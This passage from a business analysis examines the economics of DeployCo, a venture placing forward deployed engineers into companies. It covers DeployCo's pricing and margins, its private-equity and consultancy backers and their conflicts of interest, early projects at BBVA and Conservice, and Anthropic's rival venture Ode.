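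The rest come from DeployCo's own hiring and from OpenAI, which is temporarily lending it some of Jarvis's engineers. These loans may matter more than their number suggests, because the borrowed engineers already know the product teams and can tell them what customers need. Tomoro's staff worked for a consultancy until this year, and the title of forward deployed engineer doesn't by itself give them influence over OpenAI's products. When the borrowed engineers go back, DeployCo will have to maintain its connection to the product teams across two companies, or it will become an ordinary consultancy.

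### What DeployCo charges for

DeployCo had not disclosed its prices when it launched (WinBuzzer, 2026). The best account of its income still comes from a person familiar with OpenAI's financial plans, who told Vinn and Hu in March that DeployCo would charge for implementation, take a share of the revenue from products it develops and deploys, and co-own new products it creates.

Implementation fees are the simplest source of revenue. Suppose DeployCo charges the distributor $600,000 for three engineers for six months. The distributor also pays for tokens, which come to $48,000 a year if the system calls the model five times per invoice at four cents a call. The distributor would recover the fee in about nine months if its clerks use all the drafts, and in 13 months if they ignore half of them.

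Revenue sharing is harder to apply here, because an internal invoice system generates no revenue. DeployCo could charge 50 cents for each invoice, which would bring in $120,000 a year, or ask for part of the savings. The March report doesn't mention either arrangement. Revenue sharing works better when the customer sells what DeployCo builds. If a software company earned $10 million a year from a new AI feature and paid DeployCo a tenth of that, DeployCo would get $1 million a year without assigning another engineer.

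Co-ownership could be worth the most and is likely to cause the most arguments. DeployCo and the distributor might jointly own the invoice system and sell it to other distributors. But the distributor may not want its competitors to have it, especially if its clerks spent months teaching the engineers how the trade works. Axios listed companies' intellectual property among the concerns that could slow their use of AI. A contract could let the distributor keep its rules and data and give DeployCo the general-purpose code, though the two sides would have to agree on which is which. DeployCo's terms for co-ownership are not public.

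### Whether the work gets cheaper

Once a software company has written its product, adding another customer costs very little, and many established software companies keep more than 70 cents of each dollar of revenue after the direct costs of serving customers. A consultancy has to pay for the work again for each customer. This is presumably part of why Orlando Bravo questioned the long-term profits of such ventures.

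*One of the fastest-growing jobs in Silicon Valley* (Fore, 2026) put the engineers' pay at more than $188,000. With taxes, benefits and travel, a reasonable guess at the full cost of each engineer is $250,000 a year. The distributor's job took 18 months of engineers' time, so it cost DeployCo $375,000 and left a gross profit of $225,000, or 38% of the fee. That assumes the engineers spend all their time on paid work. If they spend only three-quarters of it that way, the cost rises to $500,000 and the margin falls to 17%.

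OpenAI says the engineers shouldn't have to start again with each customer. It describes a cycle of "build, prove, generalize", in which engineers solve one customer's problem and turn the solution into something others can use. It has also recruited for this work. *Forward Deployed Software Engineer*, an OpenAI job advertisement, describes an engineer who designs general components for one customer and then uses them to speed up later work. Another advertisement is for engineers who join customer teams to help build reusable software. These advertisements are decent evidence that OpenAI takes the problem seriously, but they give no figures for how long the second or tenth job takes.

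AI can also write much of the code, but this saves limited time because much of the work isn't coding. If coding takes 40% of the engineers' time and AI cuts that time by three-quarters, the whole job takes 30% less time. AI may speed up other parts too, such as sorting out the four names for one supplier, but the engineers still have to wait for the distributor's managers to agree on who may see what.

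The next table compares these possibilities. The last column matters because rival firms can also use AI to write code, and customers will notice when a six-month job takes two months.

| Version of the invoice job | Engineer-months | Labour cost | Gross profit on a $600,000 fee | Gross profit on a $300,000 fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything from scratch | 18 | $375,000 | $225,000 (38%) | Loss of $75,000 |
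| AI writes most of the code | 12.6 | $262,500 | $337,500 (56%) | $37,500 (13%) |
| Engineers also reuse most of an earlier system | 6 | $125,000 | $475,000 (79%) | $175,000 (58%) |

With enough reuse, DeployCo's margin at the full fee would be similar to a software company's. If it had to halve its prices, the margin would drop to 58%, below a typical software company's but well above the 38% it would earn by building everything from scratch at the full fee. The third row may be optimistic, because invoice handling is an unusually good case for reuse. Every company receives invoices, but far fewer would buy a system that recommends weedkiller to farmers.

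Billing by the hour would also hurt DeployCo, because each improvement that made the work faster would reduce its income. It therefore has a strong reason to charge a fixed price or take a share of revenue instead.

OpenAI can profit even if DeployCo doesn't. The Decoder pointed out that consulting margins come on top of revenue from tokens, since everything DeployCo builds runs on OpenAI's models. The token revenue goes to OpenAI, while the outside investors benefit only from what DeployCo earns. OpenAI could also profit from reusable software that comes out of DeployCo's work. It says that patterns from customer work have fed into products such as its toolkit for building AI agents. If the best ideas from DeployCo's jobs end up in those products, OpenAI can sell them to everyone, including DeployCo's competitors, and DeployCo will get nothing from those sales unless its contract with OpenAI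 provides for it.

Token revenue from jobs like the distributor's would be small. A thousand such systems would bring OpenAI $48 million a year, about 0.1% of its current annualised revenue. To earn much more from tokens, OpenAI needs customers to expand from invoices to many other uses, or to uses that consume far more tokens, such as writing software.

If fees are its main income, DeployCo would need a great many engineers and customers to justify its $14 billion launch valuation. If investors value the company at 20 times its yearly profit, it would have to earn $700 million a year. Engineers who built everything from scratch for $600,000 a job would each bring in $150,000 of gross profit a year, so DeployCo would need about 4,700 of them, even before paying for offices, salespeople and taxes. With the reuse in the last row of the table, it would need only about 740 engineers at the same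 fee, or 2,000 at half the fee. Those engineers would have to complete about 1,500 jobs a year at the higher fee, or 4,000 at the lower one.

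## How the investors are meant to bring in customers

DeployCo would have to sell about 1,500 jobs a year like the distributor's to justify its launch valuation, even if its engineers reused most of their earlier work. OpenAI says DeployCo's partners sponsor more than 2,000 businesses, and its consultancies and systems integrators work with many thousands more. If each of the 2,000 bought one job, that would be about 16 months of sales at the required rate. After that, DeployCo would need repeat orders or customers from elsewhere.

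The investors may also be able to influence fewer than 2,000 businesses. Sponsoring a company usually means owning it through a fund, but several of DeployCo's backers mostly buy minority stakes. OpenAI did not say how many of the 2,000 its partners control.

### What an introduction is worth

A software supplier normally has to win over each customer's managers separately, which can take months. A buyout firm that owns 50 companies can introduce DeployCo to all 50 chief executives. Axios' *Private equity is partnering with Big AI* (2026) argued that this was much faster for OpenAI than approaching each company itself, and that the first jobs could be a trial run for work with companies that have other kinds of owners. Buyout firms also influence how their companies budget for software and AI, according to three people cited in a March Reuters report available on LexisNexis.

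The buyout firm can gain from an introduction both as the customer's owner and as a shareholder in DeployCo. Suppose its fund owns all of the building-supplies distributor and, like Brookfield, has put $500 million into DeployCo for a stake of about 3.6%. If the clerks use all the drafts, the invoice system adds $792,000 a year to the distributor's profit after token costs. A buyer who values the distributor at ten times its annual profit would pay $7.9 million more for it.

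| Source of the fund's gain | Calculation | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| A more valuable distributor | 10 × $792,000, minus the $600,000 fee | $7.3 million |
| A share of DeployCo's gross profit on the job | 3.6% of $225,000 | $8,000 |

This comparison may understate the second gain, because DeployCo might do a similar job every year and its shares might also sell at a multiple of its profit. But even at 20 times profit, that gain would be only about $160,000. The fund's stake in DeployCo becomes valuable only if thousands of companies buy, and no single investor's introductions make much difference to that number.

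The fund would also get the $7.3 million without owning any of DeployCo, as long as the distributor could hire the engineers. Investing therefore makes sense as a way for a firm to improve its companies only if it gets the firm engineers sooner, or on better terms, than an ordinary customer. It may well do so. Todd Sisitsky, the president of TPG, told analysts in August that there was a "tremendous disconnect" between the supply of and demand for forward deployed engineers. Each year the distributor waits for engineers costs it $792,000.

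### What an owner can make a company buy

An investor that owns most of a portfolio company can press it to buy AI, but the company's directors have duties to the company and to any other shareholders, so they can't sign a contract just because it suits the owner. An investor with a minority stake can only recommend the purchase. The Next Web therefore overstated the investors' control when it described their portfolio companies as "a captive enterprise customer base".

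Owners also have practical reasons not to force a supplier on their companies. They hire managers to hit profit targets, and a manager who had no choice of supplier can blame that for missing them. Marsh's *Why mandates aren’t the answer for portfolio programs* makes this point about group insurance, which buyout firms often arrange for all their companies together. It argues that the most successful programmes attract companies with better prices and broader cover instead of compelling them to join. Marsh is a broker that sells such programmes, but that also means it has presumably seen what happens when owners make them compulsory.

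The buyout firm Blackstone offers a more encouraging precedent for OpenAI. BNN Bloomberg reported that Blackstone steered hundreds of its portfolio companies to CoreTrust, a bulk purchaser, which saved them almost $200 million, and later agreed to buy CoreTrust. Even so, Blackstone's Peter Wallace suggested that companies needed persuading, saying that high inflation made it "easier to get more people on it".

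Buying through CoreTrust is also much easier than hiring DeployCo. A company that changes where it buys its packaging gets the discount at once, without anyone having to work differently. With DeployCo, the distributor's clerks have to trust the drafts, and the owner can't force that even though it can order the managers to sign the contract.

Nobody has reported that any investor promised a specific number of customers, though the unpublished commercial agreements with three of them might contain such promises. According to 赵, DeployCo was still choosing its first customers at the end of July and planned to favour companies with a long-standing relationship with OpenAI. That suggests the investors' companies don't automatically come first, although TPG said a few days later that DeployCo had begun work at Conservice, one of TPG's companies.

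### Why TPG invested

TPG gave its fullest account of the investment on its earnings call of August 4, 2026. The money came from three of its businesses: TPG Capital, which does large buyouts; Tech Adjacencies, which holds most of TPG's direct stakes in AI developers; and Hybrid Solutions.

TPG's chief executive, Jon Winkelried, argued that DeployCo provides the engineering but that changing a company "requires really more than that". It also takes people who understand the business's processes, know its managers and have reorganised companies before, which TPG says it has done for many years. At the distributor, for example, an engineer can build a system that handles invoices from all three firms but has no authority to merge their accounts departments. A TPG partner on the distributor's board could press for that. Brookfield's *Deal Debrief* (2026), a podcast episode, makes a similar pitch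 for combining OpenAI's technology with Brookfield's operating expertise.

This account is flattering to TPG, which earns its fees partly by claiming to be good at running companies. But Gartner's Chandrasekaran, who had no stake in the deal, also found that the AI companies lacked the expertise it describes. The account is probably right about large reorganisations and less relevant to small jobs, which existing managers can handle.

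TPG also expects DeployCo's work to help it value companies it might buy. Sisitsky said the firm now often includes a significant effect from AI in its forecasts for companies it is considering. Suppose a company earns $20 million a year, and TPG has learned from DeployCo's work elsewhere that AI could add $2 million a year. At a price of ten times profit, TPG could bid up to $20 million more than a rival unaware of that potential and still expect the same return. The advantage lasts only until other bidders make the same estimate, and some soon will, because DeployCo has 19 partners.

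The firms may also have had less flattering motives. Some private-equity investors told Vinn and Hu that buyout firms were under pressure from their own investors to show a clearer AI strategy, and an investment in DeployCo gives them something to show. Axios described an offensive reason, that the firms might own part of a very valuable new kind of consultancy, and a defensive one, that they know they lack AI expertise and want ready access to it.

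### Why other firms declined

Two people told Vinn and Hu that the private-equity firms that turned down both OpenAI's and Anthropic's ventures were worried about flexibility as well as profits. The only firm anyone has named is Thoma Bravo, which had doubts about long-term profits.

In April 2026 Thoma Bravo instead announced a partnership with Google Cloud that gives its companies easier access to Google's Gemini models and lets them find customers through Google's online marketplace, according to Constellation Research's *LLM giants just love private equity partnerships* (2026). Nobody has reported that Thoma Bravo had to invest in a joint venture to get these terms. The deal supports the sceptical investors' point that a large buyout firm can deal with AI companies directly.

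However, Thoma Bravo specialises in software. Its companies employ programmers who can connect a model to a database themselves, so it needs DeployCo much less than a firm that owns distributors and hospitals does. A distributor can already get access to a model but needs help connecting it to its databases.

A better argument against investing is that a buyout firm could apparently get priority access without doing so, by hiring the consultancy Bain & Company, one of DeployCo's own backers. Bain & Company (2026) announced that its private-equity clients and their portfolio companies would have priority access to the work it does jointly with DeployCo. The offer covers only joint work, and the consultancy's fees would add to the cost, but it makes early access look like a weak reason to lock up hundreds of millions of dollars for five years.

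The sceptics also thought that investors would gain little without board seats or other terms that only the lead partners would get. This is a fair warning for the smaller investors, though a 17.5% minimum return would be a meaningful gain even without those terms, if they got it. As of May, three of the largest buyout firms, KKR, Carlyle and EQT, had joined neither venture, and Axios raised the possibility that they would see more value in staying unaffiliated.

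### The buyout firms' conflicts of interest

A buyout firm that steers its companies towards DeployCo is recommending a supplier it partly owns, but it would lose money if they paid too much. If the distributor overpaid by $100,000, the fund that owns it would lose the whole $100,000 and get back at most $3,600 through its stake in DeployCo. It might get back nothing, because the minimum return fixes what investors receive across a wide range of outcomes. The firm as a whole would do no better if one of its funds owned the distributor and another owned the stake, although the second fund's investors would gain slightly at the expense of the first's.

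A bad choice of supplier seems a more realistic danger than a high price. A firm's partners may want to show OpenAI that they bring in customers, or show their own investors that the AI strategy is working. A portfolio company might then hire DeployCo when a cheaper product would have been enough, or start a project that its managers have no time for. TPG at least has a reason to keep an open mind about which models to use, since it owns stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic.

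The law offers some protection. Foley & Lardner (2026), an American law firm, points to SB 21, a March 2025 Delaware law that covers deals between a company and its controlling shareholder. A court can't block such a deal or award damages over the conflict if a committee of at least two disinterested directors approved it, or if most of the disinterested minority shareholders freely voted for it. Either approval is enough unless the deal takes the company private. Holding a committee meeting for every $600,000 job would be impractical, so a careful firm would probably ask for approval of standard terms. If a fund owns the whole company, there are no minority shareholders to protect, and the fund's own investors have to rely on the disclosure that the SEC requires.

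Foley & Lardner was more worried about the software companies the same firms own. Buyout firms bought many of these assuming that customers would keep paying per user and spend over 10% more each year. If DeployCo's system replaces the distributor's invoice software, and the same buyout firm owns the maker of that software, the firm has helped one of its companies by taking a customer from another. Foley & Lardner notes that the same fund may even own both companies.

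TPG played down this risk on its August call. It considers about three-quarters of TPG Capital's software holdings extremely well positioned for AI. In the fund with the most exposure, it classes about 5% of the portfolio as threatened by AI. TPG is judging its own investments, so these assessments may be optimistic. Refusing to back DeployCo would not have saved the threatened companies, because their customers can buy AI from another supplier. A stake in DeployCo is therefore partly a hedge for a firm that owns a lot of older software businesses.

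Board seats could cause a separate problem, because American antitrust law limits when the same person or firm can serve on the boards of competing companies. Foley & Lardner counts more than two dozen such overlaps undone or prevented by the authorities since 2022. If TPG has a DeployCo board seat, it may have to be careful about holding seats at other companies that sell AI consulting.

### BBVA as customer, investor and salesman

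BBVA was an OpenAI customer long before it invested in DeployCo. It gave 3,300 employees ChatGPT accounts in May 2024 and later expanded to 11,000, according to OpenAI. An OpenAI engineer then helped the bank rebuild a credit-risk analysis tool, and the tool's accuracy rose from below 60% to 80%, 赵 reported. BBVA now owns part of DeployCo and plans to bring DeployCo's services to its own business clients.

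BBVA therefore profits if other companies believe its AI projects went well, which makes it a less independent source than an ordinary customer. But it was a customer for two years before it invested, so it evidently didn't start buying from OpenAI to support an investment, and it knew more about the engineers' work than most of the other investors did.

Because BBVA serves as a channel to other businesses, a small manufacturer hoping to renew a loan with the bank might find it awkward to turn down its suggestion of an AI supplier. There is no sign that BBVA has pressured anyone, but it would be sensible for the bank to keep its lending staff out of these introductions and tell clients about its stake.

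### Why the consultancies paid for a competitor

McKinsey, Bain & Company and Capgemini already sold much of what DeployCo sells. In February 2026, OpenAI signed up McKinsey, Boston Consulting Group, Accenture and Capgemini to help large companies adopt Frontier, its platform for AI agents. Fortune (2026) reported that McKinsey and Boston Consulting Group would mostly advise on strategy, while Accenture and Capgemini would connect the systems. That division was never very strict. OpenAI's partner listing *McKinsey & Company* says that the consultancy also redesigns workflows and builds and deploys agents, which is close to what DeployCo does.

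Capgemini and Bain & Company have explained their investments. Capgemini (2026) expects closer access to OpenAI's research and product teams and a greater share of a growing market. It also says that DeployCo is meant to train and work with consultancies like itself. Bain & Company will work with DeployCo on private-equity firms' portfolio companies, a market in which it calls itself the global leader. It argues that strategy and technology are both needed. McKinsey does not seem to have publicly explained its investment, though it gave similar reasons for joining the February alliance.

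These explanations are more convincing than they might look, at least for the next few years. DeployCo has hundreds of engineers, too few to serve thousands of companies without help, while Bain & Company alone has 19,000 employees. OpenAI has separately put $150 million into a network of consultancies, including Boston Consulting Group, Bain and Accenture, to help sell and install its products. The consultancies could not have stopped DeployCo by refusing to invest, and as investors they may at least see where it is heading.

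OpenAI expects DeployCo to learn from its partners' experience of changing companies and to apply what works more widely. If it succeeds, customers may eventually need fewer consultants. The consultancies that invested would then replace some of their lost fees with a share of DeployCo's profits, but probably not much, because that share is small and capped.

A client that asks McKinsey which AI supplier to use is now asking a part-owner of one of the candidates. Bain & Company also advises buyout firms on which companies to buy, and uses OpenAI's technology in that work. If it tells a client that AI could add $2 million to a target's profit, it may later earn fees from trying to deliver that increase. Consultancies have long had conflicts of interest like these, and the usual remedy is to disclose the stake and let the client seek a second opinion.

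### How hard it is to leave

Introductions are worth more to OpenAI if the customers stay. Matt Kropp argues, reasonably, that a customised model is hard to replace, although his employer, Boston Consulting Group, earns money from helping companies adopt OpenAI's products. *Forward Deployed Lock-In* (2026), an essay by the investment firm Activant Capital, goes further. It argues that a customer that only uses a model through an API can drop it when the contract ends, but that the cost of switching is orders of magnitude higher after engineers have spent 18 months building code into a company's main workflows.

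Activant Capital conflates dependence on OpenAI's model with dependence on DeployCo's engineers. Much of what the engineers built for the distributor would work with any good model, including the links between the supplier's four names, the rules on who may see which prices, and the 1,000 test invoices with agreed answers. To change models, the distributor would have to rewrite the instructions, run the tests again and watch for new kinds of mistakes. If that took two engineers one month, it would cost about $67,000 at the rate DeployCo charged for the original job.

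Even this modest cost could keep the distributor from switching. It spends $48,000 a year on tokens, so a rival at half the price would save it $24,000 a year, and switching would take nearly three years to pay off. But a customer that spends so little is not worth much to OpenAI. Activant Capital imagines one engineer's work leading a customer to buy $5 million of API usage a year. A half-price rival would save that customer $2.5 million a year, which would pay for a lot of rewriting and testing. Its system would presumably be harder to move too, but switching costs still seem least likely to stop OpenAI's largest customers from leaving for a cheaper rival.

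The distributor may depend on the engineers for longer because it has few programmers of its own to maintain the system. If DeployCo co-owns a product, handing the work to another firm could be even harder. The customer can reduce this risk by insisting on full documentation and the right to let others change the code, which are much easier to get before signing the contract.

Customers can put software between their systems and the model that lets them swap one model for another. Activant Capital, a technology investor that may have invested in companies selling such software, expects large buyers to start demanding it. IBM, which also wants to sell to companies owned by buyout firms, argues that businesses need a mix of models. The Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to data, also makes switching easier because it reduces the work of connecting a customer's data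 to a new model. Some banks, defence companies and European customers may also be unwilling, or not allowed, to depend on one American supplier.

Buyout firms have their own reason to insist that their companies be able to switch suppliers. They plan to sell each company within a few years, and a buyer will pay less for one that can't function without a particular supplier whose prices might rise. Constellation Research questioned whether a firm should standardise its whole portfolio on one family of models. A firm with 50 companies on OpenAI's models could bargain for a discount, but a price increase would affect all 50 at once.

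## What DeployCo has done since its launch

By early December 2026, nearly seven months after its launch, DeployCo had hundreds of engineers, had agreed to buy two companies, and had one publicly named customer of its own. It does not appear to have published any revenue, customer numbers or results.

### The public record

OpenAI said at the launch that the engineers would build "production systems that deliver measurable results", but so far there is much more public information about hiring than about results.

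| Subject | What is public |
|---|---|
| Customers | Conservice, named by TPG; no total |
| Engineers | Hundreds, some on loan from OpenAI |
| Purchases | Tomoro (agreed in May) and Northslope (agreed in July) |
| Leadership | Arnaud Fournier is technology chief; no known chief executive; Brad Lightcap, who ran the venture before launch, said in August that he was leaving OpenAI |
| Revenue | No known figure |
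| New capital | None known since the launch |
| OpenAI's $1 billion option | No known use |

WinBuzzer noted in May that DeployCo had launched without announcing any customers. Conservice was probably among its first customers, since DeployCo was still choosing them only days before TPG named Conservice in early August. DeployCo probably also earns some revenue from Tomoro's existing clients.

OpenAI has said little about DeployCo since its launch. By November 10, OpenAI's *AI Adoption* news page, which covers how businesses use AI, listed eight posts from after the launch. One from October is titled "What forward deployed engineering means at OpenAI", but no title mentions DeployCo or a customer. This is only weak evidence of slow progress, since OpenAI keeps its customer stories on a separate page and large companies can take months to let a supplier name them.

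DeployCo's revenue is probably still tiny next to OpenAI's. If it had 400 engineers, all on paid work, and charged the same rate as in the invented building-supplies example, about $33,000 per engineer per month, it would take in about $40 million a quarter. That is 0.4% of OpenAI's third-quarter revenue, so very little of the recent growth in OpenAI's sales to businesses can have come from DeployCo's fees.

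If all $4 billion arrived at the launch, the investors' minimum return of 17.5% a year would have added a little under $400 million to their claim by early December. At the distributor's 38% margin, the same 400 engineers would have earned about $35 million of gross profit in that time. The comparison shows how much DeployCo has to grow by 2031, although nobody would expect a new services company to cover such a return in its first seven months.

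DeployCo has had little need for OpenAI's other $1 billion. At $250,000 each, 400 engineers cost $100 million a year. Even if DeployCo paid $1 million for each of Tomoro's 150 engineers, the purchase would have used less than 4% of the launch money. If the option's price is fixed, OpenAI also has a reason to wait before exercising it.

The first real figures on DeployCo may come from its investors. TPG reported its third-quarter results in early November, and Basis Report's *TPG Earnings Beat Masks $15.7M Net Loss* focused on the loss. Readers can learn almost nothing about DeployCo from that loss, because TPG invested through its funds, and even a $1 billion stake would be 0.3% of the $327 billion it managed at the end of June. Brookfield's listed affiliate may be more informative because it has to account for its $500 million investment, though it could combine DeployCo with other holdings.

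### BBVA's credit-risk tool

The most detailed account of an OpenAI engineer's work for one of DeployCo's backers concerns BBVA's credit-risk tool, whose accuracy rose from below 60% to 80%. The bank's risk team had spent months on the tool, which analyses the risk that borrowers won't repay. Fran Martínez López, who leads changes to how the risk department works, told the Wall Street Journal that the engineer then showed the team a new way to build it, according to 赵. The new design included AI agents that evaluated other agents' output.

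赵 does not define accuracy. The bank's experts probably reviewed the tool's answers, or the reports it drafted, and counted how many were right. The figure would then depend on how strict they were, such as whether one wrong number failed a whole report or only one line of it. The figure probably isn't the share of borrowers whose repayment the tool predicted correctly, because most borrowers repay. If 3% of them default, a tool that always predicts repayment is right 97% of the time, so 80% would be a very poor score.

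The tool's error rate more than halved, from over 40% to 20%, but analysts still have to check every draft. Suppose an analyst takes three hours to write a credit report and one hour to check a draft, and has to write the report from scratch whenever the draft is wrong. At 60% accuracy, the average report takes 2.2 hours, a saving of 27%. At 80%, it takes 1.6 hours, a saving of 47%. The engineer's work could have been worth a lot to BBVA even though the tool is far from reliable, as long as the analysts catch the bad drafts.

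It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the checking agents. Suppose the first agent gets 60 of 100 cases right. A checking agent spots 28 of the 40 wrong answers, mistakenly rejects 6 of the 60 right ones, and sends all 34 back for another attempt. If second attempts are also right 60% of the time, about 20 of the 34 come back right, which brings the total to 74 with the 54 right answers the checker accepted. To reach 80, second attempts would have to be right about three-quarters of the time. That is possible if the checker explains what went wrong, but otherwise it seems optimistic, since the first agent got most of those cases wrong.

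Checking could therefore plausibly explain most of the gain, but other changes may have mattered too. The engineer gave BBVA a whole new design, and the bank may also have moved to a better model during the work. BBVA could separate these effects by running the same cases through the new design without the checkers, and through the old design with the current model. The number of cases also matters, because a rise from 12 to 16 right answers out of 20 could easily be luck, but a rise from 120 to 160 out of 200 could not.

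The engineer came from OpenAI's own team, so the case is evidence about the methods DeployCo is inheriting, not about DeployCo's own performance. Engineers on loan from that team will presumably work the same way, but those from Tomoro may get different results. BBVA's stake in DeployCo gives it a reason to praise the work, but its account is more candid than most success stories because the bank admits that its own team had been stuck below 60%.

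### Conservice's utility bills

Conservice, which manages utilities for other companies, will be a better test of DeployCo itself. DeployCo is automating how Conservice takes in bills and resolves the ones that need special attention. TPG said in August that the project also uses machine learning to improve quality control. The work seems very similar to the work on the distributor's invoices.

Jon Winkelried of TPG said that OpenAI's talent and TPG's experience were "already unlocking value in our portfolio". He gave no figures for Conservice, and it was probably too early to have any. TPG evidently tends to share good figures when it has them, as it did on the same call for Boomi, another of its companies, which sells software that connects other programs. More than 60% of Boomi's new customers were adopting its AI product, and the company was earning over $100 million of what TPG called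 "AI-activated" recurring revenue. TPG credited Boomi itself with developing the product, which fits the view that software companies need DeployCo less than others do.

Two of DeployCo's lead investors also own stakes in Conservice. TPG agreed to buy a majority and Advent kept a significant stake, according to Davis Polk's *TPG acquisition of majority stake in Conservice*. Conservice's contract with DeployCo is therefore weak evidence that companies without such owners want to hire DeployCo. Another large shareholder might normally question a majority owner's choice of supplier, but Advent owns part of DeployCo too. But a failed project would hurt both firms as owners of Conservice, so they have little reason to persist with a system that doesn't work.

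The parties expected TPG's purchase of Conservice to close in the first quarter of 2026, shortly before DeployCo launched. Buyout firms often make large changes soon after taking over, so Conservice may well be reorganising its work in other ways at the same time. That would make it harder to tell how much of any improvement came from DeployCo.

If TPG publishes results, the share of bills that the system handles by itself will be easy to misread as the share of work saved. The distributor's system posted 60% of invoices without help, but those invoices had taken up only 24% of the clerks' time. More useful figures would be how long an exception takes before and after the system is introduced, how many errors get through, and how much Conservice paid.

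### Whether deployment is the bottleneck

DeployCo's business case depends on the idea that companies already have good enough models and mainly need help using them. Winkelried told TPG's shareholders that DeployCo was meant to address "implementation bottlenecks" at large companies. Fournier thinks the gap between what models can do and what people use them for has never been wider, 赵 reported, and TPG's Peter McGoohan expects the market for AI services to reach hundreds of billions of dollars. Channel Insider's *OpenAI DeployCo Expands Enterprise AI Services Push* also says that most companies have access to AI but struggle to fit it into their work, and quotes Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, on the "insane amount" of technical and process work required. Winkelried, McGoohan, Fournier and Levie all stand to gain if businesses believe they need this help.

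BBVA's experience supports them. The bank had thousands of ChatGPT accounts and a team working on the problem, but its tool was still wrong more than 40% of the time. If the model stayed much the same, one engineer who knew how to use it made a large difference.

Surveys are harder to interpret. A quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures reported in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026), but the share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. Most of these businesses could buy the same models at the same prices, so access doesn't explain the difference. Computing firms may be better at deployment because they employ so many programmers, but today's models may also be better at those firms' work, especially writing code. Some businesses may also have little use for AI. A hairdresser with two employees, for example, doesn't process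 many invoices, so not all of the other three-quarters are potential customers for DeployCo.

McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found that 37% of surveyed companies reported any effect of AI on their operating profit. That share had not changed, even though models had improved a great deal. This is some evidence for the deployment explanation, because more companies should have begun to see an effect if weak models were the main obstacle.

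It isn't strong evidence, though. The survey question would count a company the same way in both years even if its gain grew from $1 million to $10 million. New systems take months to build, and competition can force companies to pass their savings on to customers. A better model may also change little until it is good enough for people to stop checking its work. The distributor, for instance, let its system post invoices without review only where it was right 99.5% of the time.

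The research group Epoch AI has the best evidence that the models themselves still hold companies back. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), it tested six recent models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of its employees on any task. Measured against that standard, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. In research tasks, the models relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings, problems that connecting them to a company's databases wouldn't fix.

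However, research is unusually demanding, and two of Anthropic's models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre. Reading utility bills needs less judgement, and the right answer is usually easy to check. Engineers can also compensate for some of the weaknesses that Epoch AI found, for example by making a model try again, as BBVA's checking agents may do.

But Epoch AI also found that models preferred their own output to better human work, so an AI checking AI work may be too lenient. If the checker in the BBVA example caught only 12 of the 40 wrong answers, the final score would be about 65 out of 100 instead of 74. The gap between OpenAI's and Anthropic's models also suggests that some customers could gain a lot by changing models, which is awkward for DeployCo because its business is deploying OpenAI's.

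Both explanations can be true, because the two limits multiply. Suppose a model could reliably do half of a company's office work, but the company has set it up for only a tenth of that half, so it does 5% of the work. Perfect deployment would raise that to 50%, while a perfect model with the same poor deployment would raise it only to 10%. A company that has already connected AI to everything can gain more only from a better model. Deployment is probably the tighter limit for routine paperwork at midsized companies, which favors DeployCo. Model quality probably matters more for open-ended analysis, where DeployCo's engineers could charge the most.

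### Evidence that would separate the two

DeployCo's investors could run a good experiment at little extra cost, because forward deployed engineers are scarce and some companies have to wait for them anyway. TPG could choose 20 portfolio companies with similar paperwork, give them all the same models, and randomly pick ten to get engineers first. If those ten cut the cost of processing a bill by 30% in a year and the others cut it by 5%, lack of help with deployment was clearly a large part of the problem.

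Systems already in use can provide evidence even sooner. When OpenAI releases a model, DeployCo's engineers can put it into a customer's system, change nothing else, and rerun the old test cases. They can also sort the system's failures by cause.

| Test | Result that points to deployment | Result that points to the models |
|---|---|---|
| Draw lots for engineers, with the same models for everyone | Companies with engineers save much more | Both groups save about the same small amount |
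| Put a new model into an unchanged system | Results barely improve | Results improve a lot |
| Sort failures by cause | The system lacked data or permission, or staff ignored a correct answer | The model had what it needed and still got the answer wrong |

No single test is conclusive. For example, a new model might barely improve the results because neither model can avoid the remaining errors, so DeployCo would also need to look at the failures.

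DeployCo's engineers probably collect much of this information already, since they have to test a system before a customer will rely on it. The outside investors should want to see it, because if new models produce most of the gains by themselves, customers will have less reason to pay DeployCo for its engineers, while OpenAI can collect the revenue through tokens and subscriptions.

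## Other ways AI companies put their models into businesses

Anthropic announced a venture much like DeployCo on May 4, 2026, a week before DeployCo launched. OpenAI and Anthropic also work through consultancies and employ their own deployment engineers, but they fund these efforts in different ways.

### Who owns Anthropic's venture

Anthropic founded a company with the buyout firms Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman and the bank Goldman Sachs. The partners described it as a standalone firm that would bring Claude, Anthropic's AI model, into businesses' main operations (Anthropic, 2026). Apollo, General Atlantic, Leonard Green, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund GIC and the venture-capital firm Sequoia Capital also invested. The firm had no name until July 15, when the partners introduced it as "Ode with Anthropic" (Hellman & Friedman, 2026).

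The partners' announcements give no sums. The $1.5 billion figure comes from press reports such as SiliconANGLE's *New Anthropic-, Blackstone-backed AI services firm acquires Fractional AI* (2026), which loosely credited the whole amount to the four founding partners. Hwang, a reporter at the Korean news site DigitalToday, wrote that Anthropic, Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman contributed $300 million each and Goldman Sachs $150 million. These amounts total $1.05 billion, so the other five investors presumably provided the remaining $450 million. Parekh, citing the Wall Street Journal, also reported that the three largest investors contributed around $300 million each. Goldman Sachs's smaller contribution may explain why the July announcement no longer listed it as a founding partner.

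OpenAI says it controls DeployCo, but Anthropic has not said that it controls Ode. If every investor paid the same price per share, Anthropic's $300 million bought a fifth of Ode, and Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman could together outvote it. But Anthropic may have received extra shares for its name and engineers, as OpenAI evidently did at DeployCo.

A stake that small would also change the accounting, because Anthropic would normally not consolidate Ode. If Ode lost $400 million in a year, Anthropic would report about $80 million on a single line, while OpenAI would have to include all of a similar loss at DeployCo in its operating results. The idea that a joint venture could absorb the engineers' cost before a listing therefore fits Ode much better than DeployCo. Anthropic has since applied to list its shares, filing its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on October 26. The ownership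 figures above come from press reports, and the filing's figures would take precedence if they differ.

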